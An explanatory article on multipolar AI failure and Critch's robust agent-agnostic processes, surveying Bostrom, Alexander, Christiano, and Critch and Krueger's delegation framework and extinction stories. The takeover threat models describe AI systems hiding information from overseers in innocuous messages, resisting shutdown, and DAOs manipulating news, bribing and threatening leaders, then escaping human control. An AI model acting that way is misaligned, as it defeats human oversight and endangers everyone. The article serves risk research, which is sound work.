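# Multipolar AI failure and robust agent-agnostic processes

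## One misaligned agent or many interacting ones

Multipolar AI failure is a catastrophe that arises from the interaction of many AI systems, and of the companies, governments and people who use them, with no single one as its main cause. The idea comes from research on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Most early work in that field dealt with the danger that one very capable machine with the wrong goals would overpower everyone else. In a 2020 report, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued for more attention to cases with many machines and many users. A year later, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch named the kind of process he feared. A robust agent-agnostic process involves many agents and tends toward the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps.

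### Terms

The *principal* of an AI system is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. For example, a bank is the principal of the program that sorts its loan applications. A system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its principal wants. An intent-aligned system can still fail at what it tries to do, and it can harm others while faithfully serving its principal. The definition covers one system and one principal, and does not address what happens when many principals with conflicting aims each have their own system.

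A world is *unipolar* if one AI-enabled power dominates it and *multipolar* if several coexist. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers call it slow or fast depending on how long it lasts. In a slow takeoff, firms and states have time to adopt the new systems, copy one another and react, whereas a fast one might happen entirely inside a single laboratory. Speed and polarity are separate questions, and Critch describes multipolar failures in both slow and fast takeoffs. Speed still affects polarity, because a short takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up with the leader.

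### The lone superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of the single dangerous machine in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Bostrom argues that if a machine can improve its own design, each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and its ability may rise very quickly, in what he calls an intelligence explosion. The leading project could then pull so far ahead that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely.

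What the machine does with that position depends on its goals. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, ability and final goals are largely independent, so a highly intelligent machine might pursue almost anything. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. These steps include gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching the machine off, which could bring it into conflict with people, who own resources and might try to switch it off. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presents his conclusion that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself only a serious possibility.

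Much depends on how large a lead the machine could build. Readers debated this in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. They discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even that would give the team only a modest share of world output (a billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

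Another reader offered Cortés and Pizarro as a precedent, since each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local rebels explained much of their success. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a machine could also find allies among human factions, and might win a war that looked from outside like a war between people. In that case, even a lone machine would win partly because of conflicts among humans.

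Bostrom discusses worlds with several powers but concentrates on those with one. A commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* suggested that he does so because a multipolar world may well become unipolar within decades or centuries, and because a single ruler is easier to analyse. But being easier to analyse doesn't make an outcome more likely, and a few decades would be long enough for competing powers to do irreversible damage before any of them won.

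### A game between two firms

The case for worrying about interaction among agents rests on collective-action problems. In these, each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had all acted differently.

Take two firms, Alder and Birch, whose AI systems decide on business loans. Each firm can keep human review, with staff who check the system's decisions before they take effect, or it can drop review. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

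- Customers bring in 20 altogether. The firms split this evenly if they have the same policy. A firm that alone drops review answers faster, and takes 14 against its rival's 6.
- Review costs a firm 2.
- For each firm that drops review, uncaught errors cost *both* firms 3, because customers lose trust in the whole trade.

| | Birch keeps review | Birch drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps review** | Alder 8, Birch 8 | Alder 1, Birch 11 |
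| **Alder drops review** | Alder 11, Birch 1 | Alder 4, Birch 4 |

If both keep review, each earns 10 and pays 2 for staff, which leaves 8. If Alder alone drops it, Alder earns 14 and loses 3 to errors, which leaves 11, while Birch earns 6, pays 2 for staff and loses 3 to errors, which leaves 1. If both drop it, each earns 10 and loses 3 to its own errors and 3 to the other's, which leaves 4.

Alder's managers do not know whether Birch will keep review, but Alder earns 3 more by dropping it either way. If Birch keeps review, Alder earns 11 instead of 8, and if Birch drops it, Alder earns 4 instead of 1. Dropping review brings Alder 4 in extra business and saves 2 on staff, but new errors cost it 3. Birch's managers face the same payoffs, so both firms drop review and earn 4 each, although both would prefer the 8 they would have earned if both had kept it. Each firm's decision to drop review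 raises its own earnings by 3 and lowers the other's by 7.

Nobody here is malicious, and both AI systems may be intent aligned. They try to do what their firms want but sometimes get it wrong. Trying harder to please their firms would not change the payoffs in the table, but making fewer mistakes could. If the errors from dropping review cost each firm less than 1, both firms would be better off without review and there would be no dilemma. If the errors cost more than 6, neither firm would drop review. The dilemma exists only between those values, where each firm still gains by dropping review but both end up worse off when both do.

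A promise between the firms does not help by itself, since a firm that believes its rival's promise still earns 11 by breaking its own. A fine of more than 3 for dropping review would make keeping it the better choice whatever the rival did. Repetition can also work. Suppose that the firms face the choice every year, and that each will drop review for good once the other has done so. A firm then compares 8 every year with 11 once and 4 ever after. If a dollar next year is worth *d* dollars today, review survives when

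8/(1 − *d*) ≥ 11 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*),

which comes to *d* ≥ 3/7, or about 0.43. Most firms are more patient than that. But each has to be able to see whether the other still reviews its decisions, and a regulator who wants to levy fines needs the same information. The loan applicants, whom the errors also hurt, do not appear in the table at all.

### Earlier accounts of harm through interaction

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, collects fourteen problems of roughly this kind, from arms races to the incentives of scientific journals. The title refers to an Allen Ginsberg poem in which Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, stands for what is wrong with civilisation. Alexander calls the problems multipolar traps. Parties compete for one thing, and some get ahead by giving up something else that everyone values. The others must do the same or disappear,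 and in the end their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off. Alder and Birch end up this way, each with half the market and 4 million a year less.

Alexander then asked why such traps had not already ruined the world, and found four restraints. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough that nobody has to compete to the limit. Physical limits make some kinds of cruelty unprofitable. Firms and politicians have to satisfy customers, workers and voters to win. People also coordinate, mainly through governments. He argued that technology weakens each restraint. His example is a coffee plantation that treats its pickers tolerably because otherwise they would leave. Once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, the owner has no commercial reason to care how the pickers live.

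The list doesn't measure the strength of each restraint, so a reader can't tell from it which would give way first, or how much competition that would take. Alexander remarked that societies seem to move uphill surprisingly often. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, argues that he is far too pessimistic and proposes lowering the assumed selfishness of the parties from 100 per cent to 95. If that means that a firm gives its rival's profit a weight of 5 per cent, Alder and Birch would still drop review. Dropping it gains a firm 3 and costs its rival 7, so the weight would have to reach 3/7 before the firm's choice changed. Alexander's own solution to this problem among many parties was a single superintelligence, like Bostrom's, but one that shares human values and suppresses all competition.

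Two years later, in *Ascended Economy?* (2016) on his blog Slate Star Codex, he described an economy that runs without people. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the company, and its customers become other automated companies that need batteries for their trucks. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing and building mines and factories with hardly any connection to what people wanted.

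Alexander was unsure whether the last step could happen. He imagined a steel company that sells its steel for money or for cheap enough mining robots, and a robot company that sells its robots for money or for cheap enough steel. The two could keep supplying each other forever, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. But the earliest companies have to sell to humans, later ones sell to those companies, and humans own the shares at the bottom of the chain. A closed loop would therefore have to form by accident, or through small distortions that add up over a hundred layers of companies. His one real example of an accidental loop was two pricing algorithms that bid a book on fly genetics up to more than 20 million dollars. One commenter doubted that consumers could vanish so easily, since mass automation would still leave some millions of very rich people with demands of their own. Alexander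 did not expect the scenario himself, because he thought it more likely that a superintelligence would emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) supplied the vocabulary that policy researchers now use for such cases. The paper observed that analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person does harm with a system, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain. The paper's third category, structural risk, covers harm that comes from the situation in which people act. A risk is structural if the danger would stay about the same if any one actor behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the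 slide. AI can make a situation more dangerous, for example if better tracking of submarines and missiles led nuclear states to fear a disarming strike and to escalate first in a crisis. Competition can also shape how people build and use AI.

Their example of competitive pressure is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although early reports had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because a new chief executive was thinking of closing the unit. This resembles dropping human review to keep up with Birch, though some of the pressure came from inside the company. The label "structural" can also obscure the fact that Uber's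 engineers chose to turn off the brake. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word sounds as if no particular person or organisation had been in the wrong.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to widen the policy debate, and they did not trace how structural pressure could lead to extinction. Critch objected that they paid little attention to control loops, the feedback that returns a process to its course after a disturbance. In the two-firm game, the control loop would be bankruptcy. A firm that keeps review as a matter of principle earns 1 a year while its rival earns 11, so it may not survive long.

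In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano called the sudden takeover by one malicious system a stereotype and said that failure would probably take another form. He argued that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot quickly test whether her victory would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, so companies, police forces and legislators come to rely on stand-ins such as profit, the number of complaints or the appearance of solving problems.

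For a while, people notice when a measurable stand-in for what they want goes wrong, and they correct it. As the systems grow more complex, the corrections are also found by trial and error and also aim at something measurable. States that hold back from using these systems fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In the other half of his essay, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake, and a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover.

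Christiano's essay gave a step-by-step account of how humans could lose control across a whole society. Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, doubted that the slower of its two scenarios could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and that without it they would soon lose control altogether. Christiano accepted that a robot takeover would follow his slow scenario, perhaps about a year later, so the two scenarios are closer than the essay suggests.

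Christiano had also made his whole account conditional on a failure of intent alignment. Wei Dai, another commenter, listed disasters that did not fit it, including a future in which groups of humans settle space with the help of their AI systems and each builds its own utopia, some of them terrible. Christiano considered this a different problem, unrelated to intent alignment as such. His essay therefore does not cover catastrophes that occur even though every system does what its own principal wants. Critch and Krueger took up that case the following year.

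## Four ways people can delegate to AI systems

Critch and Krueger published their report in May 2020 and limited it to one outcome, human extinction. Bostrom also counts futures in which people survive but civilisation stagnates or goes permanently wrong. Critch and Krueger left those out because people agree more easily on what extinction is than on which other futures are equally bad. Critch explained many of their choices in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview named after the report, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

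### Prepotence

The report's central term is *prepotence*. An AI technology is prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a robot that sells cheap solar panels door to door until hardly anyone needs fossil fuels. It would transform world politics, but it would not be prepotent, because people could stop it by not answering the door.

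Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might each be enough. A system might do science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, and expand its activities in ways people could not match. It might copy itself and use up resources too fast for anyone to react, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal. Or it might be so persuasive that states hand over control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

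None of these abilities amounts to superintelligence, so a system could be unstoppable without surpassing people in most fields. Critch and Krueger also avoided that word because Bostrom's case that a superintelligence would be unstoppable relies on ideas such as instrumental convergence, which assume that the machine behaves roughly like a rational agent. Whether a system is prepotent depends only on its effects. The report also counts any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system, whoever built them and whether or not they cooperate. An economy of machines could therefore be prepotent even if their owners could switch off any one machine.

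Alder and Birch, the two lending firms in the earlier example, could restore human review as soon as both agreed to. By the test of unanimous agreement, their race is therefore not prepotent, however much harm it does. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that people could likewise still stop climate change if they all agreed to. Competition leads to prepotence only if it produces something that agreement can no longer undo. Critch and Krueger mention a related case, in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point and never does, but they set it aside. That leaves out much of what people fear from competition, since rivals can fail to agree for a very long time.

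The report calls prepotent AI *misaligned* if the human species could not survive it. Under this definition, a system that kept everyone alive but miserable would not count as misaligned, and Critch later said that "unsurvivable" would have been a better word. Critch and Krueger expect prepotent AI to be misaligned unless people work to prevent it, and they call their reasoning the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would remove something people need, just as most planets would kill them. But engineers would not pick a machine's effects at random from all possible changes, so the comparison with planets applies only if nobody takes any care. Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough.

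### From one assistant to many

Critch and Krueger use the word *delegation* for handing a task to AI systems, and they organise their report around it instead of alignment. The meaning of alignment is fairly clear for one system and one person, but if several people want different things, it is unclear whose wishes should count. With several systems, it is also unclear whether each must serve its own user or all of them together must behave well.

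The report classifies delegation by the number of principals and then the number of systems, so single/multi delegation means one principal and several systems. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he began using these labels in 2018, in a course on AI safety at Berkeley, because his students kept mixing up the scenarios. In each case people need three abilities. *Comprehension* is understanding how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is conveying what it should do. *Control* is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down.

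An invented hospital, Ashgrove, can show how these three abilities get harder to maintain. It begins with single/single delegation, in which one AI assistant decides who gets a bed and who goes home. Comprehension means that the staff can predict how the assistant will treat both typical and unusual patients. They cannot do this by imagining themselves in its place. Critch and Krueger cite an experiment on an image classifier that was 86 per cent accurate. Changing one pixel in each image could make it misclassify 68 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 73 per cent in the wrong answers.

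Ashgrove's managers also have to instruct the assistant well. If they ask only for shorter waits, it may send people home too early. Control means they can stop it, but stopping it is dangerous if nobody else knows which patients are where, so it has to hand over its work first. After ten years of relying on the assistant, the hospital may have nobody left who can do the job.

Ashgrove then adds an assistant that orders drugs and another that sets the nurses' rotas, which makes this single/multi delegation. Staff now have to understand the messages between the assistants as well as each assistant. Engineers could train the systems to write readable messages, but the systems might then learn to hide information in harmless-looking text. Instruction now includes dividing work among the assistants. The bed assistant could fill a ward for which the rota assistant has scheduled no nurses, even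 though each has followed its instructions.

Researchers can study such problems with a mathematical model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In this model, several decision-makers each see part of a situation and act on what they see, and all receive the same score. The shared score rules out conflicts of interest, so any failure comes from poor communication or a poor division of labour.

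Control is harder because shutdowns that are safe one at a time may be unsafe together. A hospital can function if one doctor stays at home with a cold, but not if all its doctors do so on the same day. A partial shutdown can also be dangerous. If every air traffic controller stopped work and the pilots did not, an ordinary take-off would become extremely dangerous. Critch and Krueger propose research projects for most parts of their framework, but for single/multi control they list only problems.

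Now suppose that Ashgrove and two other hospitals, Brook and Carrow, share one assistant that decides which hospital each of the region's ambulances goes to. In this multi/single case, comprehension is almost as easy as with one hospital, since all three can use the same tools to study the same system. One new problem is privacy, because members of a joint committee may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the assistant could learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop.

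Instruction changes much more, because the hospitals can disagree about both facts and aims. Critch and Krueger cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's result that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can bring their estimates to within ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information. That is about 100 bits if ε is 0.1. Real hospitals rarely start from the same assumptions, and no exchange of facts will settle whose patients matter more. Each hospital also has a reason to exaggerate its needs, so the assistant would need a rule that does not penalise honesty, like the rules of auctions in which bidders never regret bidding what an item is worth to them.

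The hospitals also have to decide who may shut down the shared assistant. If all three must agree to a shutdown, one hospital can keep a dangerous system running. If any hospital can shut it down alone, each can threaten to do so whenever it wants something from the others.

In the multi/multi case, each hospital has its own assistant, and the three assistants compete for the same nurses, drugs and patients. Brook wants to know how Ashgrove's assistant will behave, but Ashgrove wants to keep its records and plans private. Critch also raised with the Future of Life Institute the question of whether a group understands a system once each member does, or only once the members can discuss it productively. Each hospital also has to instruct its assistant to respect people it does not serve. Critch and Krueger give the example of self-driving cars, which must protect their own passengers well enough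 to keep them as customers without endangering people in other cars.

Nobody can switch off all three assistants. Ashgrove can stop its own, but may then lose its nurses to Brook. Any hospital could also remove a shared safety rule from its own assistant. With a single principal, a shutdown only stops the work the system was doing. Here it also gives rivals an advantage, and the hospitals are in the same position as Alder and Birch.

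Competition can also push out human staff. Critch and Krueger ask whether there are roles in which nobody would gain by replacing a person with a program. People may be slower or make worse decisions than programs, and nobody can inspect their thoughts the way an engineer can inspect a program's records. If Brook's purchasing assistant deals only with partners whose code it can check, Ashgrove's human buyer will lose contracts even if she is honest and good at her job. Critch has proved that programs able to reason about each other's code can cooperate in games like the one between Alder and Birch. Critch and Krueger propose that researchers look for similar arrangements that include people, perhaps by modelling a person as a program.

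### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger doubt that the world would have only one principal and one powerful system for long. Their *multiplicity thesis* is that soon after one person or institution can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives to share control of it or copy it. They give four reasons. Outsiders will want a say in anything so influential. The system's creators may disagree over how to use it once they see what it can do, and they can earn money by selling copies. Other research groups, having seen that such a system is possible, will try to build their own.

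Even if these incentives exist, a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might stop everyone else from acting on them. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that a first system powerful enough to prevent all others was logically possible, but he called the plan to build one politically and socially "crazy". He argued that a team large enough to build it would probably include people who refused to take over the world, and that outsiders would resist. This argument depends on how people would behave, and a fast takeoff would give them less time to refuse or resist.

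Critch also expects the change to come quickly. A company cannot sell a system that does not do what its customers want, so success at single/single alignment would move powerful AI from the laboratory into the economy.

Institutions might cope with this as it happens. Critch and Krueger support that view with the Montreal Protocol, which states signed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Against it, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to competing firms' trading algorithms, and the First World War, in which generals used new weapons with old tactics. They also ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

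Fourteen years is a short time for a treaty, but a treaty that took that long would help only if AI systems took at least as long to do irreversible harm. Critch and Krueger do not predict which view will prove right. They argue only that it would be wise to study multi/multi delegation in advance.

### The types of risk

The report sorts the dangers into two tiers. Type 1 risks are ways in which people could come to deploy misaligned prepotent AI:

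- 1a, uncoordinated development: no single team is mainly responsible for the technology.
- 1b, unrecognised prepotence: one team is responsible, but does not realise that the technology is or will become prepotent.
- 1c, unrecognised misalignment: the team knows that it is prepotent, but not that people could not survive it.
- 1d, involuntary deployment: the team knows both facts, and the technology gets out against its wishes.
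- 1e, voluntary deployment: the team releases it anyway, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

Type 2 risks are social conditions that make type 1 events more likely:

- 2a, unsafe development races.
- 2b, economic displacement of humans.
- 2c, human enfeeblement: people lose physical or mental abilities because machines do everything for them.
- 2d, impaired discussion: alarmism, party politics, secrecy or an association with science fiction keeps people from talking sensibly about extinction.

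The type 1 list is exhaustive because each entry addresses the cases that earlier entries leave out. Critch and Krueger do not claim to have found every type 2 condition.

Type 1a needs several actors by definition. In the report's example, one group runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that provides that ability, and the system finds the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the dangerous technology alone, and both may have had good commercial reasons to continue even if some members saw the danger. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that the most likely risks are mostly of this type, though he gave no estimate and said he did not know how to solve them. He compared them to a large medical bill that a patient gets because the clinic, the doctor and the patient each failed to check the insurance.

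Some type 1d cases also involve several actors. For example, a war could weaken humanity so much that people could no longer survive a system they had previously lived with, even though nobody had altered the system.

In a development race (2a), two teams each hope that the better system will bring wealth or power, and each diverts effort from safety to get ahead. Hurried teams are more likely to overlook prepotence or misalignment, and their security is likely to be worse. A losing army might release its system in desperation. Critch and Krueger propose designing AI systems that several parties can steer together, so that a team afraid of losing has an alternative to racing. This would replace multi/multi delegation with multi/single delegation.

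Sharing control might also make the parties more cautious. Critch imagined a committee in which one member would accept some risk to humanity for a cure for ageing and another would accept it for space travel, but neither would accept it for the other's goal. But competition law limits how far companies can cooperate, and rivals would have to trust each other with what they were racing for.

Economic displacement (2b) could lead to an economy that runs without people, like the one Alexander imagined in 2016. In the report's version, automated companies drive out the ones that people run, and later move into mining, oil and forestry. Once these companies no longer needed people, humans would have nothing to trade and so no influence over what the companies did. The machine economy might then be prepotent. Its waste and resource use could make the Earth uninhabitable unless the leading companies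 cooperated to protect people who brought them no income. Critch suggested to the Future of Life Institute that such an economy might cool the planet by 30 degrees so that its supercomputers could run faster.

The weakest step in this argument is from losing trade to losing control. People without jobs can still own the companies, tax them, regulate them or send soldiers, and a machine economy is prepotent only if all of these would fail. Critch and Krueger write that such an economy "could" be prepotent, and refer to Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control, but they do not explain how property and government would fail. Critch returned to the idea in 2021 with a longer story, the Production Web.

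The report's text also blurs the line between the tiers. It lists displacement as a type 2 condition, but describes the growth of a fully mechanised economy as a type 1a risk. If displacement went far enough, it would itself be the uncoordinated catastrophe that it is supposed to make more likely.

### Is a company one principal?

Telling the four cases apart requires counting principals. Critch and Krueger count an institution as one principal if it is so united and well organised that an AI system can treat it as a single person. They say that determining when an institution meets this test is an open research question. In the interview, Critch gave the example of an institution with "one goal, like profits".

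Suppose Ashgrove belongs to a company with many shareholders, which uses one AI system to plan its business. The shareholders elect a board, which appoints a chief executive, and the system takes instructions only from her, so on most days the company looks like a single principal. If all the shareholders want only the highest return, her instructions can express what they want.

But some shareholders may want a dividend this year while others want growth over twenty years, and voting does not always turn such differences into one goal. Take three shareholders with equal stakes, who rank three plans from best to worst:

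| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First shareholder** | Expand | Pay a dividend | Cut prices |
| **Second shareholder** | Pay a dividend | Cut prices | Expand |
| **Third shareholder** | Cut prices | Expand | Pay a dividend |

Two of the three shareholders prefer expanding to paying a dividend, two prefer paying a dividend to cutting prices, and two prefer cutting prices to expanding. Each shareholder's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. An AI system that tried to learn the company's preferences from these votes would find no best plan.

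Parts of the report support treating a company as one principal, and others support treating it as several. The definition allows a company to count as one principal, but the report also compares an AI system that serves a committee to a chief executive who weighs her shareholders' wishes by the size of their investments, which is a multi/single case. Both descriptions can fit the same company at different times. A company is a single principal as long as its own procedures settle disagreements before an instruction reaches the system, but not when factions dispute the instruction itself or who has the right to switch the system off. As the multiplicity thesis suggests, such disputes become more likely as the system becomes more powerful, so a company could move from single/single to multi/single delegation even if it gains no shareholders.

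The answer also affects what intent alignment would achieve. A system that faithfully carries out the chief executive's plan is intent aligned with her. But whichever of the three plans she chooses, two of the three shareholders would have preferred another, and Ashgrove's patients and nurses are not among the principals.

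## Stories of extinction that no single agent causes

In November 2020 Critch recommended several areas of research on AI with many users and many systems, but he gave no example of how people might die without that research. He gave examples in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021. The essay contains four versions of a story about automated companies, the Production Web, and two versions of a story about a sudden war. Humanity dies out in all six, and no person, company or AI system is the main cause in any of them.

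Critch asked readers to judge the problems before asking him for solutions. He thought people could solve them but did not try to show how.

### The Production Web

The first version (1a) begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", programs that study a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the programs can also direct staff for them and settle quarrels between employees. Companies in nearly every industry adopt the programs, some replace their chief executive with one, and companies that hold back begin to fall behind.

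The automated companies close deals faster and more inventively, and they begin trading heavily with each other. Some are in materials, property, construction and utilities, while others are "precision manufacturers", whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies make everything they need, and this closed circle is the production web. One member writes a program that does the work of software engineers, including improving the management assistants. Within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.

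For a while people do well, because the web sells them plenty of goods very cheaply. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves government auditors without a paper trail. The companies' own board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can make a legal case either, because American antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are getting bargains.

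Eventually everyone agrees that people cannot survive if the companies keep pursuing their goals. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to appease anyone. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines do not, until nobody can live.

Critch loosely describes each company's objective as "maximizing production" in its industry. He adds that the real objectives are large networks of numbers that nobody can read, shaped during the early boom in management software. Critics soon asked whether such companies were simply misaligned, a dispute covered in the next section.

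The story explains how losing trade leads to losing control, a step missing from the 2020 report. The owners cannot tell what their companies are doing, the auditors have no records, the courts see no harm, and an attack would cut off people's own supplies. Some of these obstacles are weaker than others, because a government that cannot audit a company's currency can still refuse to let the company operate until it keeps readable books. Critch addresses that possibility in a later version.

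### The same ending by other routes

In the second version (1b), engineers lose their jobs before managers do. The original algorithm turns plain instructions into computer code, and companies use it to automate their programming departments, sometimes including the chief technology officer. Because companies must also negotiate with customers and suppliers, some use the coding program to build automated negotiators. A program that makes management decisions arrives later and directs the coding programs. The rest of the story is the same as before.

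In the third version (1c) the banks adapt. Some automate themselves to handle the rapid flow of payments, so the companies don't need a separate currency and the paper trail remains. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries ask for less to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. When citizens ask governments to shut the companies down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they do nothing.

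This is the most informative of the slow versions because a human institution does what it should and the outcome is still extinction. Competition between countries undoes what the banks and regulators achieve. But Critch put that competition into the story. It might end differently if the largest economies agreed on one reporting rule and refused to trade with companies that broke it, but he did not write that version.

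The fourth version (1d) reaches the point of no return in little more than a year. To get people to use its new digital currency, a fictional company called CoinMart gives away software for automated bargaining, which developers use to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These programs look for profitable deals between other parties, arrange them by email and take a commission. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict human institutions very reliably. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to do business with DAOs. By day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

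In the second half of the year one rich DAO buys control of large property companies and builds free solar-powered houses. At first 100,000 carpenters with robot helpers build 10,000 houses a day, and by the end of the year robots build 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might object to falling prices receive cars and yachts. Early in the second year a DAO persuades the heads of all the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, in some cases by sending armed drones to visit them. Three DAOs then cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

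In all four versions, automation increases, humans gradually lose control, and they finally go extinct. People object too late because they benefit early on. Critch attributes all four to competitive pressure to produce. The fast version, however, also relies on DAOs that manipulate the news, buy off opponents and threaten heads of state. Without competition between the DAOs, it would still be a frightening story about a few scheming machines, whereas the slow versions would be harder to tell without competition. Critch accepts that a single powerful agent could also cover the planet in factories, but he thinks this is more likely with many agents, because competition favours those that produce fastest.

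Two years later Critch retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. The Production Web illustrates cases in which nobody in particular is. In this version some companies keep their human workers out of idealism and quickly fall behind. The automated companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, goals they learned by imitating human executives. The ending is also less certain. People have to decide together when and how to stop the web by force. At best they succeed and face decades of hardship, possibly with famine. At worst they fight a war with the companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

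By the 2020 report's test, a web that people could still shut down by agreement would not be prepotent, however much the shutdown harmed them. The retelling therefore depends more on the difficulty of agreeing. Critch and Russell make this point in their analysis, where companies hand over control to work faster and to trade with other fast companies, and people fail to agree on when to slow down. Once the loop has closed, the companies have no commercial reason to protect anyone.

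The stories offer some precedents for an industry that its makers cannot stop. Oil companies, and for many years tobacco companies, resisted regulation by influencing the regulators. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up defending the trees. The ants are a reasonable analogy for dependence. The oil and tobacco companies are weaker precedents than they seem, because much of the resistance came from people who owned them, worked for them or bought their products. A web of companies without human employees would lack many of these allies, although it would still have customers.

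### Flash War

In the war story, countries A and B each use AI to watch the other's arsenal in order to deter an attack. In one version, each country lets its detection system retaliate automatically against the enemy and the enemy's allies. A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone.

In the other version, people are in charge. Each country appoints staff to monitor its system's output and publicly orders them to respond to any perceived attack with annihilation. Country A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, and the same war follows.

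The human team makes no difference because it has no information of its own and is not allowed to hesitate. A person who could check a second source, or who doubted the alarm and waited, might prevent the war. But each country announces its orders publicly so that the other will not count on hesitation. According to Critch, the two versions share the process of deterring major threats with major threats.

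He adds that a slower war may be less likely to kill everyone because it gives peacemakers more time, though it could still do so. He imagines a world war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots to hunt the other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left.

### The definition

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among several agents that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch illustrates the two adjectives with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The walk is *robust* because when one friend gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is *agent-agnostic* because different people lead at different times. Whoever is in front chooses the route and the others follow, so the group arrives no matter who leads.

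A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, or agent-agnostic without being robust. Suppose a founder pushes a product through lawsuits and a factory fire, but the plan ends when she retires. The process was robust but depended on one agent. A neighbourhood clean-up that any resident could organise, but that rain would cancel, is agent-agnostic but fragile.

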